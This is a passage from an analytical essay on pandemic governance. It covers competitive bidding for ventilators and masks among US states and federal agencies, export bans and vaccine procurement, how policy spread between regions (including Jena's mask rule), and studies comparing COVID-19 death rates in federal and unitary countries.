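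Congress later provided $6.1 billion in relief funds for stockpile supplies, Healthcare Dive reports. The stockpile's management improved less. An audit described in Government Executive (2024) found that the main guidance document dated from 2014 and did not reflect which agency now ran the stockpile.

### States, hospitals and federal agencies as rivals

On 16 March, President Trump told governors to try to find ventilators and other equipment themselves, arguing that buying directly would be faster. Days later he said the federal government was "not a shipping clerk", a remark a congressman recalled at a July 2020 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Reviewing Federal and State Pandemic Supply Preparedness and Response* (2021). The advice had some basis, since state officials knew their own hospitals, and California had 21 million N95s in its own reserve, more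 than the federal stockpile sent to the entire country.

But the federal government was buying in the same market as the states. On 19 March Charlie Baker, the governor of Massachusetts, told Trump that his state had followed the advice and then lost three large orders to federal buyers. California's emergency director, Mark Ghilarducci, testified that the federal government had diverted or suspended his state's orders of swabs and face shields, and that 3 million N95 masks were also diverted. California lost other orders when the Chinese government shut down manufacturers or stopped shipments.

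New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said that states had pushed the price of a ventilator from $25,000 to $45,000. Good Morning America quoted him as saying that New York bid $25,000, California offered $30,000, Illinois $35,000 and Florida $40,000. These figures were his illustration at a press conference, not audited bids, but New York did agree to prices that high. It paid $69 million for 1,450 ventilators, or about $47,700 each, to a California engineer with no record of supplying them, and none arrived.

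Federal buyers made similar mistakes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) signed a $55 million contract for 10 million N95s with a tactical training company that had never supplied medical equipment and whose parent company was bankrupt. FEMA canceled the contract in May after the company failed to deliver any masks. FEMA also spent $10 million on testing supplies from a company that was six days old, then told states not to use them because of suspected contamination. California had about 760,000 units of these supplies in quarantine that July.

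Federal purchasing was also split among agencies, including HHS, FEMA and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *VA COVID-19 Procurements* (2021) that the VA had committed more than $4 billion to COVID-19 purchases but still had trouble getting protective equipment, partly because its inventory system was outdated.

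### A bidding war with three states

Suppose factories can deliver at most 100 ventilators this month, at a normal price of $15,000 each. Three states together have 100 patients who need one. State A is rich and also wants a large reserve in case its outbreak grows. State B wants a smaller reserve. State C is poor and wants only enough for its current patients.

| | Patients in need | Ventilators wanted | Most it can pay for each | Result of bidding | Result of pooled buying |
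|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 30 | 70 | $45,000 | 70 | 30 |
| State B | 30 | 50 | $30,000 | 30 | 30 |
| State C | 40 | 40 | $20,000 | 0 | 40 |

The states want 160 ventilators at $15,000 each, but only 100 are available, so they bid up the price. State C drops out above $20,000. The other two still want 120, and the price rises to $30,000, the most State B can pay. State A gets the 70 it wants, and State B gets the remaining 30. The states have spent $3 million on ventilators that would normally cost $1.5 million, and State A has 40 unused machines while 40 patients in State C have no ventilator.

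If the states buy together and nobody else is bidding, they can pay about $15,000 per ventilator and send the ventilators to the patients. State A gives up its reserve, but it can draw on the shared supply if its outbreak grows. Patients benefit mostly from the allocation, not the lower price. If a foreign government offers $28,000, the states have to match it and save only $2,000 per ventilator, but State C's patients still get ventilators.

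Pooled buying works this well only if the buyer knows where the patients are. If the states have equal populations and the pool divides the ventilators by population, State C gets about 33 and seven of its patients go without one. States also have a reason to exaggerate their needs if they expect to receive only part of what they request. Fierce Healthcare reports that federal officials complained that states had overestimated their needs. But the officials had little means of checking. In the summer of 2020, the head of the federal supply task force testified that the government still had no information on what the states held in their stockpiles.

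### When high prices create supply

The example understates the benefits of competition because it holds supply fixed. Suppose another company could make 60 ventilators a month from the second month at a cost of $18,000 each. A price of $30,000 would give it a strong reason to start. There would then be 160 ventilators, as many as the states wanted, and the price would fall to $20,000 or less, low enough for State C to buy the last 40. If a pooled buyer had refused to pay more than $15,000, the company would not have started production and the shortage would have continued.

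High demand did attract producers. The senior Republican at the House hearing said that by July, 3M had doubled its output of N95s to 100 million a month and distillers had switched to hand sanitizer. Without waiting for the federal government, California made its own deal, worth close to $1 billion, with BYD, a Chinese maker of electric vehicles that had started producing masks. The masks did not pass American certification until June, but BYD then supplied tens of millions under the contract.

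The same prices also attracted brokers who had no masks to sell. Money could not quickly relieve every bottleneck. One distributor told congressional staff that the raw material for gowns was "unavailable at any price", at least in the quantities it needed. I think the case for competition is strong over several months but weak over the few weeks when hospitals were running out of supplies. A pooled buyer that keeps prices low can also still increase supply by paying companies to expand, as the United States later did with vaccines.

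### A central buyer that overpaid

A central buyer does not automatically get a good price. In 2014, HHS signed a contract with the medical equipment company Philips to develop a ventilator for the stockpile, with an option to buy 10,000 at $3,280 each. Development ran late, and HHS repeatedly extended the deadline. On 21 January 2020, Philips offered to speed up delivery, but HHS took six weeks to reply. On 11 March, HHS agreed to a contract change that removed every delivery deadline before September 2022.

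The White House then negotiated a second contract for 43,000 ventilators at $15,000 each. *The Trump Administration's Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), a report by the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy, concludes that the two models were functionally identical. Staff investigators found no sign that officials had tried to bargain. Ninety-two other American buyers had ordered the more expensive model from Philips, and some paid only $9,327 per machine for orders as small as one.

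The investigators put the possible waste at up to $504 million, the $11,720 price difference multiplied by 43,000 ventilators. This overstates the loss, because HHS had already paid Philips about $14 million to develop the cheaper ventilator, which adds roughly $1,400 to the cost of each one. Philips argued that it could not quickly mass-produce that version, though it had begun rolling out the more expensive one only in March. HHS ended the second contract after the report appeared, saving more than $400 million, as the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2020) acknowledged.

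The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report in an election year, but its comparison with other buyers is hard to dismiss. White House officials settled the terms before the department's professional contract officers became involved. Because there was only one buyer, a single poor negotiation set the price of 43,000 ventilators.

### Airbridge, the Defense Production Act and regional pacts

On 29 March, FEMA began paying to fly supplies from Asia for six large medical distributors under Project Airbridge. CNN (2020) reported that each flight cost $750,000 to $800,000. Air freight cut delivery time from about 36 days to 4. In return, the distributors had to sell at least half of the cargo to their existing customers in the worst-affected areas. They could sell the rest to anyone and did not have to report their prices, according to *Information Provided by Medical Distribution Companies*,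 a memo by the Democratic chair of the House oversight committee (Maloney, 2020).

FEMA counted 227 completed flights by 18 June, which had helped bring in 937 million gloves but only about 1.5 million N95s. According to HSToday, the main finding of the DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA Did Not Provide Sufficient Oversight of Project Airbridge* was that the flights added to already large inventories and that FEMA had not properly assessed whether the distributors needed the flights. Ghilarducci thought that Airbridge had filled some gaps but had also raised prices and left states with almost nothing to buy in Asia.

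Airbridge sped up transport but did nothing to stop American buyers from bidding against each other. The distributors had asked FEMA to tell them which places to supply first, and one distributor called the lack of a federal buying arrangement "one of the biggest missed opportunities". Distributors stood to gain from partnering with the government, but California, which had lost orders to federal buyers, also wanted central purchasing.

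In March, Trump also invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets federal agencies require companies to fill government orders ahead of others. Agencies used it first for ventilators and N95s, according to GAO's *Defense Production Act*. Prioritizing federal orders makes other buyers wait longer without adding to the supply of masks, but the Act can also finance new production, which does relieve a shortage. Congress provided $1 billion for purchases under the Act, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *GAO addresses opportunities to increase transparency*. By 1 September, federal agencies had supplied about 92.4 million N95s, RAPS reports, but GAO still found gaps and no clear plan for filling them.

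States also tried to coordinate with each other. On 3 May, New York and six other northeastern states announced that they would buy medical equipment together, too late to prevent the bidding of March and April. In August, six states led by Maryland planned a joint order of 3 million rapid tests, partly to assure manufacturers that it was worth expanding production. Lending worked sooner than joint buying. Under an existing emergency compact, California lent ventilators to New York, New Jersey, Michigan and others whose outbreaks peaked earlier. But states can lend equipment only when they don't all need it at the same time.

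### Export bans

National governments also competed with each other and, unlike American states, they could stop supplies from leaving. In early March 2020, France requisitioned masks and Germany banned most exports of protective equipment, even to other members of the European Union. Italy had asked its EU partners for help and at first received none through the EU's emergency system. French authorities held up millions of masks that the Swedish company Mölnlycke stored in Lyon, some of them bound for Italy and Spain.

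An export ban helps the country that imposes it for a while, because local hospitals face less competition for supplies. Foreign hospitals get fewer supplies, which is another spillover. Bans also invite retaliation, and a country that keeps its own masks may lose access to another country's fabric or ventilator parts. Manufacturers have less reason to expand if they can't sell abroad at the higher price.

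The European Commission, the EU's executive body, could limit the damage that export bans did among EU members. In mid-March it required authorization for exports to countries outside the EU and pressed members to lift their bans on each other. This restored much of the internal market by moving the barrier to the EU's outer border. No institution had similar power worldwide. By late April, 80 countries and customs territories had restricted exports of medical goods, according to the World Trade Organization. That month the United States restricted exports of N95s, surgical masks and gloves. After the White House pressed 3M to stop supplying Canada and Latin America, the company warned that other countries might retaliate. They then agreed that 3M would import 166.5 million masks into the United States over three months and keep supplying Canada and Latin America.

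### Vaccine buying by the United States, the EU and COVAX

Governments had more time to organize vaccine purchases, and the United States used it well. Operation Warp Speed, announced on 15 May 2020, backed several vaccines based on different technologies and paid companies to start large-scale production before trials had finished. This risked wasting money on vaccines that failed, but it avoided waiting months to build factories for those that worked. The European Commission negotiated purchases for the EU's 27 members. COVAX, run mainly by the vaccine alliance Gavi with the WHO and a research coalition, pooled orders for countries at all income levels.

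| | Operation Warp Speed | EU joint purchasing | COVAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement for the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 22 July 2020, 100 million doses | 11 November 2020, 200 million | 22 January 2021, up to 40 million |
| First doses | 14 December 2020 | 26–27 December 2020 | 24 February 2021, delivered to Ghana |
| Position at the end of March 2021 | About 45 doses given per 100 people | About 16 doses given per 100 people | Just over 30 million doses shipped |

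Warp Speed was better at buying vaccines than at delivering them. Officials aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but only about 2.8 million had received a first dose by then. In September, GAO had recommended that HHS set a time frame for a national distribution plan. States ran most of the vaccination campaign, and many lacked staff and money until Congress provided more funds in late December. By 21 April 2021, the country had given over 200 million doses.

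The EU's joint purchasing kept Germany from outbidding Bulgaria and offered each member doses in proportion to its population. It also got lower prices, paying about 12 euros for a Pfizer dose while the United States paid $19.50. But the Commission negotiated slowly, and AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million of the 120 million doses the EU expected in the first quarter of 2021. Saving about $10 on each person's two doses was a poor bargain if it contributed to even a few extra weeks of restrictions. Exports also contributed to the EU's slow start. It had allowed 77 million doses to leave by late March, while the United States had exported almost none. By the end of July, the EU had overtaken the United States in doses per person.

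COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but shipped its billionth only in mid-January 2022. Rich countries had already reserved most of the early supply in their own contracts, and COVAX initially lacked the cash to compete. In the ventilator example, this is like letting State A buy its 70 first and then asking the other two states to pool their money for what remains. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and when cases surged in India in March 2021, the country largely stopped vaccine exports for months.

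## How states and regions learned from one another

American governors bid against each other for masks, but they could also see which policies worked in other states. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis gave the best-known description of this idea, called laboratory federalism, in 1932, when he compared a state to a laboratory that could try something new without endangering the others. Governments learn little from these "laboratories of democracy" if every state tries the same policy, if nobody measures the results in a comparable way, or if leaders ignore what worked. In the spring of 2020, most governments copied lockdowns before anyone could know the results. Mask rules are a better example of learning, partly because infections were growing more slowly when governments introduced them.

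### Learning or imitation

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy from one government to another. Officials may adopt a policy because they have seen it work elsewhere, or they may copy their neighbors for fear of looking negligent if they act last. The dates of adoption can look the same in both cases.

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) covers 36 OECD countries from 15 January to 30 March 2020. Almost 80 percent of them adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March, although their hospitals, age structures and outbreaks differed greatly. School closures and bans on public events were among the most common measures.

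One study modeled how soon each country adopted each nationwide measure after its first confirmed case. A country's rate of adoption was about 32 percent higher for each country in its region that had already adopted the measure. A country's own death rate predicted adoption poorly. More democratic countries were slightly slower to act but responded more strongly to their neighbors' actions.

Some of this apparent imitation may have been learning. A government that closed schools before its country's first COVID-19 death, for example, may have been responding to what was happening in Italy, where hospitals were already filling up. Neighboring countries also tend to have outbreaks at about the same time and follow the same news. Sebhatu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate learning from emulation or pressure.

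Most governments that acted in that fortnight could not have seen what closures had done elsewhere in Europe, because the effects took two weeks to appear in case numbers. China's experience suggested that a severe lockdown worked, but did not show whether closing schools mattered more than closing bars. Copying other governments was still sensible while cases were doubling every few days, but when nearly all governments adopt the same measures at once, few places are left for comparison.

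American states had more room to differ because the federal government left most closures to them. Christopher Adolph and his colleagues compared the effects of politics, local caseloads and other states' policies on when states acted, and found that politics mattered most. *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* notes that Republican governors were slower to issue stay-at-home orders and, later, mask mandates, though it names the Republican governors of Maryland, Ohio and Massachusetts as exceptions. *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy* concludes from earlier research that partisanship shaped state policy more than geography or the severity of the outbreak did, at least until the Delta variant spread. It also cites a July 2020 poll in which 86 percent of Democrats but only 48 percent of Republicans said they wore a mask whenever they went out and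 might meet others.

Local governments sometimes acted when their state didn't. *Creatures of the state?* finds that Democratic counties in Republican states were especially likely to issue their own stay-at-home orders. It also finds that orders in Republican counties were more common where the population was dense, the virus had arrived early or the state had little capacity to test. These counties made up for inactive states, but they weren't necessarily copying a policy that had worked elsewhere.

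### Comparing the results

Regions can't learn much from each other if they count cases differently. Suppose two states each have 1,000 new infections in a week. One tests widely and finds 400 of them, while the other finds 100. The second state looks four times safer, and a governor who relies on the published figures may copy the state that tested less. Deaths are harder to miss, but they usually come two to three weeks after the first symptoms.

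*Who Counts Where?* (2021) checked what regional governments in 15 federal democracies published on their websites and found that coverage of deaths, testing, hospital admissions and patients' characteristics varied. Data quality was associated with the capacity of the public health system, the decentralization of public money and the quality of democratic institutions. Case studies of Brazil, Spain and the United States also point to the role of organizations outside government. In the United States, for example, volunteers at the COVID Tracking Project, hosted by the magazine *The Atlantic*, compiled state figures every day for about a year.

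These associations don't establish that any one factor produced better data, but they suggest that the freedom to experiment doesn't by itself give regions the means to compare results. Germany had an advantage because its national disease agency, the Robert Koch Institute, published case numbers for all 401 districts, and testing rules were similar across the country. Economists later used this central record to estimate the effect of one city's mask rule.

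### Masks in Jena

Jena is a university city of about 110,000 people in the German state of Thuringia. Its first known cases, on 11 March 2020, were people returning from skiing in Austria, many of whom worked at the university hospital. One of them started an outbreak at the hospital, and on 20 March it ordered all staff involved in patient care to wear surgical masks. *Introduction of mandatory masking in health care and community* (Pletz, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) reports that 31 of 306 staff members tested positive before the rule and only 4 of 1,005 afterward. The comparison is rough, because staff tested during the outbreak were probably at higher risk than those tested later, and the city also locked down on 20 March.

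The hospital showed its results to the city's health officials. On 31 March the city published its own order, which took full effect in shops and on public transport on 6 April. Surgical masks were scarce, so the city accepted cloth masks and scarves, and local businesses and volunteers made many of the masks. New cases soon fell almost to zero.

Mitze, Kosfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Face masks considerably reduce COVID-19 cases in Germany*, compared Jena with a "synthetic" Jena, a weighted average of other German districts. They chose the weights so that this artificial city matched the real one in earlier case numbers, population structure and health care. *Quantifying the preventive effect of wearing face masks* gives the counts per 100,000 people:

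| | 6 April | 26 April | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena | 142 | 158 | 16 |
| Synthetic Jena | 143 | 205 | about 62 |

This is a reduction of about 75 percent, but in a city of Jena's size it amounts to fewer than 20 new cases instead of the roughly 70 that the comparison predicts. The gap also appeared within a week, which is suspiciously early because the median time from infection to registration was 10.5 days. A publicity campaign that began on 30 March may explain this, because people could have started wearing masks before they had to.

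Jena had also taken many other measures before Thuringia did, or on its own, including a two-week curfew. Mitze and colleagues therefore reran the analysis with various start dates in mid-March and found no clear break before April. They also ran it as if other districts had adopted masks on 6 April, and few of those districts showed a comparable decline.

The effect was smaller outside Jena. In eight larger cities that required masks by 22 April, new cases fell by about 51 percent relative to their synthetic counterparts. Masks reduced the daily growth rate of infections by about 47 percent in the larger cities, but by only about 14 percent across all 32 districts that required them by then. People in other places were already wearing masks voluntarily by that date, and residents of Jena may have followed every rule more carefully because their city was the first. Masks probably reduced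 infections in Jena, but other places shouldn't have expected a 75 percent reduction.

Differences among American states suggest the same conclusion. According to *Mask use in community settings in the context of COVID-19*, one analysis estimated that requiring employees of public businesses to wear masks nationwide could have reduced cumulative cases through the end of May 2020 by 21 percent, with a wide plausible range of 9 to 32 percent.

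By 22 April every Land had announced a mask rule, 16 days after Jena's took full effect. The economists' study did not appear until December, so politicians acted on simple case counts and public opinion, and perhaps also on changing expert advice. But Mitze and colleagues report that the German public's confidence in compulsory masks came mainly from Jena. Jena had adopted the rule from a hospital because of its measured results, and the Länder then adopted it without Merkel and the premiers having to come up with the idea themselves.

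### What divergence cost

Lax restrictions in one state during an epidemic can endanger other states, which Brandeis assumed a state's experiment would not do. Even strict restrictions affect how people behave elsewhere.

Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, studied whether stay-at-home orders in some American counties affected people's movements in others. They used location data from tens of millions of phones to measure how many people left home and how many places they visited in 2,502 counties from 1 March to 18 April 2020. They compared changes in counties under stay-at-home orders with changes at the same time in counties without them. To find spillovers, they added two measures of a county's exposure to other counties' orders, one based on where its visitors came from and the other on where its residents had Facebook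 friends.

A simple comparison suggested that a county's own order reduced the number of places people visited by 6.0 percent. Accounting for orders in geographically connected counties lowered that estimate to 4.0 percent, so a governor who ignored those other orders would have overestimated the local order's effect by half.

The effects of a state's order spread much farther through friendships than by road. If all other states issued orders, residents of a state without one would visit about 13 percent fewer places. It took orders in about a third of the states connected to it socially and geographically to match the effect of its own order. New York's order influenced Florida more than any other state's order did, so coordination among neighboring states alone would have missed an important connection.

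The same connections can weaken a policy when only one place adopts it. Holtz and colleagues found that when one county of a pair closed, travel from it to the open county rose by about half a percent. *Interdependent program evaluation* (Zhao, Holtz and Aral, 2021) later estimated that travel from locked-down to open places rose by 12 to 29 percent, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The later study also found that a state's own reopening increased movement by 2 to 3 percent, while reopening in all the other states increased it by 12 to 21 percent. A governor who kept restrictions in place could therefore lose much of their effect when other states lifted theirs.

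To estimate how much states lose by acting separately, Holtz and colleagues built a model in which each state tries to reduce movement to its own target but is harmed by every restriction it imposes. A state with a modest target relaxes its rules because it benefits from its neighbor's strictness. The neighbor then compensates with even stricter rules, which harm it more. A single planner would instead set both states' policies to give the best combined result.

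The states in the model do up to 69 percent worse acting separately than under the planner when spillovers are as large as those in the phone data. This "loss from anarchy" measures how far the states miss their targets plus the effort they put into reaching them, not deaths or national income. The loss is small when restrictions take little effort or spillovers are weak. The model also assumes that the planner and the states have the same goals, but a national government that opposed restrictions could coordinate every state on the wrong policy.

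Phone data measure movement rather than infection. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?*, a study of the Irish border, uses case counts and attributes between 7,186 and 9,611 cases in the Republic's five border counties to weaker control of the virus in Northern Ireland during the first year of the pandemic. That was 26 to 35 percent of cases in those counties, but only 3 to 4 percent of the Republic's total.

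### Different outcomes without a controlled experiment

*Assessing COVID-19 pandemic policies and behaviours and their economic and educational trade-offs* (Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) found that COVID-19 death rates in the American states up to July 2022, adjusted for age and underlying illness, ranged from 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. *Variation in mortality burden of the COVID-19 pandemic across federal states* (Kolobova, Jdanov and colleagues, 2023) estimated excess mortality in Germany, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, from March 2020 to the end of 2021. It ranged from 15.7 per 100,000 people in Schleswig-Holstein to 345.2 in Saxony.

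Such differences were a poor guide to which governments had found the right policies, because the rankings changed too much. In the first wave, excess mortality in Germany was higher in the south, where the virus had spread early, but by 2021 it was highest in the east. Republican-led American states had fewer cases and deaths per person at first, probably because the virus entered through large cities in Democratic-led states, but the pattern reversed in June and July 2020. A government that copied the states or regions that seemed most successful in May 2020 might mostly have been copying places that the virus had not yet reached.

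Thuringia lost its early advantage, and Jena's early success with masks did not protect the rest of the state. *Effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality* (Marinetti, Jdanov and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Thuringia's life expectancy in 2021 was 1.58 years lower than expected, the largest loss of any German state, compared with 0.13 years in Schleswig-Holstein. The study suggests that vaccination rates and acceptance of restrictions were lower in eastern Germany. Saxony also borders Poland and the Czech Republic, where deaths rose suddenly in the autumn of 2020. The study couldn't separate these influences from those of health care or regional policy.

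The American results are similarly hard to attribute to governors. Republican governors led five of the ten states with the lowest adjusted death rates, and Bollyky and his colleagues found no average link between a governor's party and deaths. But states that voted more heavily for the Republican presidential candidate in 2020 had more infections and deaths. Residents' behavior may explain part of this difference. Stronger health systems were associated with higher vaccination rates only in Democratic-voting states. The same investment in doctors and clinics might therefore produce different results in different states.

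An experiment would assign policies independently of such differences. Kentucky came unusually close to this when a Democrat narrowly defeated the Republican governor just before the pandemic, although Republicans easily won the other statewide offices. Courtemanche, Garuccio and colleagues (2021), in *Chance elections, social distancing restrictions, and KENTUCKY’s early COVID-19 experience*, use that result to study restrictions in a conservative state. The design is clever, but one close election provides only one chance assignment of policy.

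Governments may also choose different policies because they want different things. *From Diversity to Coordination* describes the Netherlands and Sweden as more willing to accept risk than other EU countries. A more cautious government could agree with them about what their policies did and still refuse to adopt the same policies.

### When trial and error corrected mistakes

Trial and error worked best when governments could wait for the results. Germany's common restrictions in March slowed the virus, which gave local governments time to experiment in April. When Jena introduced masks, the cumulative total of confirmed infections was growing by about 2 to 3 percent a day. At that rate, it would rise by roughly 40 to 60 percent in the 16 days it took every Land to follow. If infections had still been doubling every three days, the total would have risen about 40-fold.

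Mask rules also caused little enough disruption that officials could adopt them on incomplete evidence. If Jena's officials had been wrong, they could have withdrawn the rule without having closed schools or bankrupted restaurants. A region that tests looser restrictions takes a bigger risk, because people elsewhere may become infected before anyone recognizes the mistake. Australia's states could contain that risk by closing their borders, but most German districts and American states couldn't.

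Even clear and timely results help only if leaders are willing to use them. The other British governments, for example, didn't copy Scotland's early local measures in the autumn of 2020. Jena's residents readily accepted its mask rule, which surprised the doctors who had argued for it and made the rule easier for other politicians to copy. In the United States, where masks had become a sign of party loyalty, a governor could lose supporters by adopting a policy that had worked in a state run by the other party.

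## Death rates in federal and unitary countries

If either federal or unitary government had saved far more lives than the other, national death rates should differ clearly between the two groups. Many studies have compared them, and several found that federations did somewhat worse. But the link is weak, and outcomes varied much more within each group than between the groups. Most of these studies also used official death counts, which governments compiled under different rules.

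### Reported deaths and excess deaths

In April 2020, an untested person who died at home with a fever and a cough might be counted as a COVID-19 death in Belgium but not in Spain. *Lessons from COVID-19 mortality data across countries* (Corrao, Rea and Blangiardo, 2021) compared 11 Western countries during the first wave. Belgium included suspected cases in its count. Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom relied mainly on positive tests, while several countries reserved their tests for hospital patients. Russia attributed a death to COVID-19 only on the basis of an autopsy.

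Excess mortality avoids this problem because it covers deaths from all causes, so nobody has to decide why a particular person died. It also includes people who died because they couldn't get treatment for other conditions.

The hard part is estimating how many deaths to expect. Kontis and colleagues built 16 statistical models of weekly deaths for 40 industrialized countries. All used long-term trends, the season, deaths in the preceding weeks and major holidays, and half also allowed for unusually hot or cold weather. They projected deaths for the year from mid-February 2020 and subtracted the projection from the actual number. When they tested the method on earlier years, the projections were off by about 1.5 percent on average.

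The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between a federation and a unitary state. By official counts, federal Belgium had about 190 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people in that year and unitary Poland about 110. By excess mortality, Belgium had about 155 deaths per 100,000 and Poland about 215. Poland's official count missed roughly half of its excess deaths. Belgium's official count exceeded its excess deaths, perhaps because it used a broad definition of a COVID-19 death, though restrictions also reduced the usual winter deaths from flu and other infections.

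Estimates of excess mortality are also uncertain. Kontis and colleagues estimate 19,800 excess deaths in Canada, while the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research center, estimates about 33,900 for the same period. Kontis and colleagues' range for Germany runs from slightly below zero to 135,400. Measuring excess mortality also requires nearly complete death registration, which many poorer countries lack, so studies that cover most of the world usually use reported deaths instead.

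Corrao and colleagues also argue that excess mortality is less distorted than reported deaths because it varied much less between countries. But they compared ratios of all deaths to expected deaths, such as 1.41 for Spain and 1.04 for Germany, which look similar because expected deaths make up most of each ratio. Subtracting the expected deaths leaves 0.41 and 0.04, and measured this way, excess mortality in the 11 countries varied about as much as reported deaths. The large gaps between countries are therefore not just a result of different counting rules.

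### The spread within each group

Seven of the 40 countries in the study by Kontis and colleagues are federations. The table sorts these seven, along with examples of unitary states, by how far total deaths from mid-February 2020 to mid-February 2021 differed from the expected number.

| Change in total deaths | Federations | Unitary states |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6% fewer | Australia | New Zealand, Iceland |
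| No detectable change | None | Norway, South Korea |
| 2–5% more | None | Denmark, Finland, Greece, Cyprus |
| 5–15% more | Austria, Canada, Germany | France, the Netherlands, Hungary |
| 15–20% more | Belgium, Switzerland | Italy, Portugal, Romania |
| At least 20% more | United States | Poland, Czechia, Slovakia |

Federal and unitary countries both range from fewer deaths than expected to at least a fifth more. Deaths were more than 5 percent above expected in six of the seven federations (86 percent) and in 25 of the 33 other countries (76 percent), counting England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland separately. If one more federation had stayed below 5 percent, the federations would have had the lower share. Spain, which some researchers treat as a federation because its regions have so much power, had an increase of 15–20 percent. The American states alone varied as much as the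 40 countries did.

The ranking also depends heavily on when the comparison ends. Poland had little or no excess mortality before June 2020, and more than 90 percent of its excess deaths came after mid-September. The pattern was similar in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia. Anyone comparing countries in the summer of 2020 would have counted these unitary states as successes. Across the 40 countries, excess mortality in the first wave was almost uncorrelated with excess mortality that summer, and slightly negatively correlated with excess mortality the following autumn and winter.

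Poorer countries show an even wider spread. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* lists estimates for 16 countries up to December 2022. Its federations range from about 66 deaths per 100,000 in Australia and Nigeria to 418 in the United States, and its unitary states from 50 in New Zealand to 947 in Peru, the highest of the 16. These figures are rough. For Australia, they show a small number of excess deaths by December 2020, while Kontis and colleagues estimated fewer deaths than expected. Nigeria's figures depend on a model because so many deaths there go unregistered.

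### A regression on 113 countries

A simple comparison of groups ignores other differences, such as wealth and age. A regression tries to allow for them by estimating how deaths vary with one factor when the others stay the same. One group of economists applied this method to as many as 113 countries, using the equation

deaths = α + β × disease + δ × socioeconomic + γ × institutions + ε

"Deaths" means reported COVID-19 deaths per million people. "Disease" indicates whether a country had recently faced another respiratory epidemic, such as SARS or MERS. "Socioeconomic" covers tourism, income per person, the size of the informal economy, and the shares of the population over 64 and living in cities. The coefficients β, δ and γ measure how strongly each set of factors is associated with deaths, α is a constant, and ε is the variation in deaths that the equation doesn't explain.

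The economists were interested in the institutional factors. They recorded whether each country was federal and how limited its citizens' political rights were. They also used the Regional Authority Index, which scores how much regions govern themselves and influence national decisions. Another score measured how national the party system was, based on how evenly parties won votes across districts and how far party leaders controlled the policy agenda and the choice of local candidates. The economists ran the regression on total deaths up to each of three dates.

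| Institution | To 30 September 2020 | To 31 December 2020 | To 30 June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal constitution | More deaths, marginally significant | More deaths, marginally significant | More deaths, marginally significant |
| Greater regional authority | More deaths, significant at 5% | More deaths, significant at 10% | Not significant |
| Nationally integrated parties | Fewer deaths, significant | Fewer deaths, significant | Fewer deaths, significant |
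| Weaker political rights | Fewer deaths, significant | Not significant | Not significant |

A result is significant at 5 percent if chance alone would produce a link at least that strong less than one time in 20. The federal result does not meet that threshold. Its appearance at all three dates adds little support because the totals are cumulative, so every column includes the deaths of spring 2020.

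The economists suggest that regional authority stopped mattering because governments learned to coordinate. They may be right, and Germany's emergency brake would be an example, but Australia's leaders became less united over the same period. The loss of statistical significance doesn't prove that the effect disappeared, especially since the index was available for only 68 of the countries. The virus had also reached many more places by June 2021, and richer countries had begun vaccinating.

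In the September 2020 regression, countries with more people over 64 had fewer deaths. Old age greatly raises the risk of dying from COVID-19, so having an older population is very unlikely to have reduced deaths. More likely, the virus had barely reached some aging countries, such as Bulgaria and Hungary. The strongest evidence against regional authority comes from the same regression, and it could also reflect when the virus reached each country.

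The finding about parties is the most consistent of the four. The proposed explanation is that national party leaders who control local nominations can get local politicians to follow a common policy, and have a reason to care about harm that crosses regional borders. But countries with nationally integrated parties may also have fewer ethnic or regional divisions, which could make people more willing to follow the same rules. National parties also don't guarantee a common policy. The same two parties dominate nearly every American state, yet governors' decisions split along party lines. Even if integrated parties do help, a government can't reorganize its party system in an emergency.

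### Other studies for and against

A similar analysis of up to 90 countries followed reported deaths to February 2021. Federal constitutions were associated with more deaths in July 2020, but only at the 10 percent significance level, and not at any of the three later dates. Regional authority was associated with more deaths at all four dates, but the association weakened by more than half. Countries one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on the index had deaths 0.46 standard deviations higher in July 2020 and 0.20 higher in February 2021. One caveat in the analysis is that non-unitary countries might have been better at detecting and recording COVID-19 deaths.

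*Policy performance in crisis* (Shafi and Mallinson, 2025) makes a much stronger case against federalism. Across 80 countries in 2020, it reports an average of 69.2 deaths per thousand people where regions had a lot of authority and 4.5 where they had little. These figures can't be population rates and appear to be total deaths in thousands. The paper gives the United States 351 deaths per thousand, which would be more than a third of all Americans, and the country had reported about 350,000 deaths by the end of that year.

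Comparing total deaths can make federations look worse, because they tend to be large and large countries have more deaths. India had 149,000 deaths, far more than most unitary states, but in a population of nearly 1.4 billion that is about 11 per 100,000, a tenth of the American rate. The paper's regressions adjust for population density and age but not for population size. If the regressions use the same totals, the strong link between regional authority and deaths may mostly reflect population size.

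Shafi and Mallinson also measured how abruptly governments changed their policies during 2020. They had expected federations to delay and then change policy suddenly, since more people can block a decision. On their scale, where higher values mean more abrupt change, countries with strong regions averaged 0.85 and those with weak regions 0.86. These averages give no sign that federations changed policy more abruptly, though the measure doesn't show whether a government acted early enough.

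The best-known recent study in favor of decentralization has a different weakness. *Has regional decentralisation saved lives during the COVID-19 pandemic?* (González López-Valcárcel and Lopez-Casasnovas) compared regions within European countries. Regional authority made no significant difference to deaths between March and September 2020. But between 2020 and 2021, deaths from all causes rose less, or fell more, in countries whose regions had more authority. The authors take this as support for coordinated decentralization.

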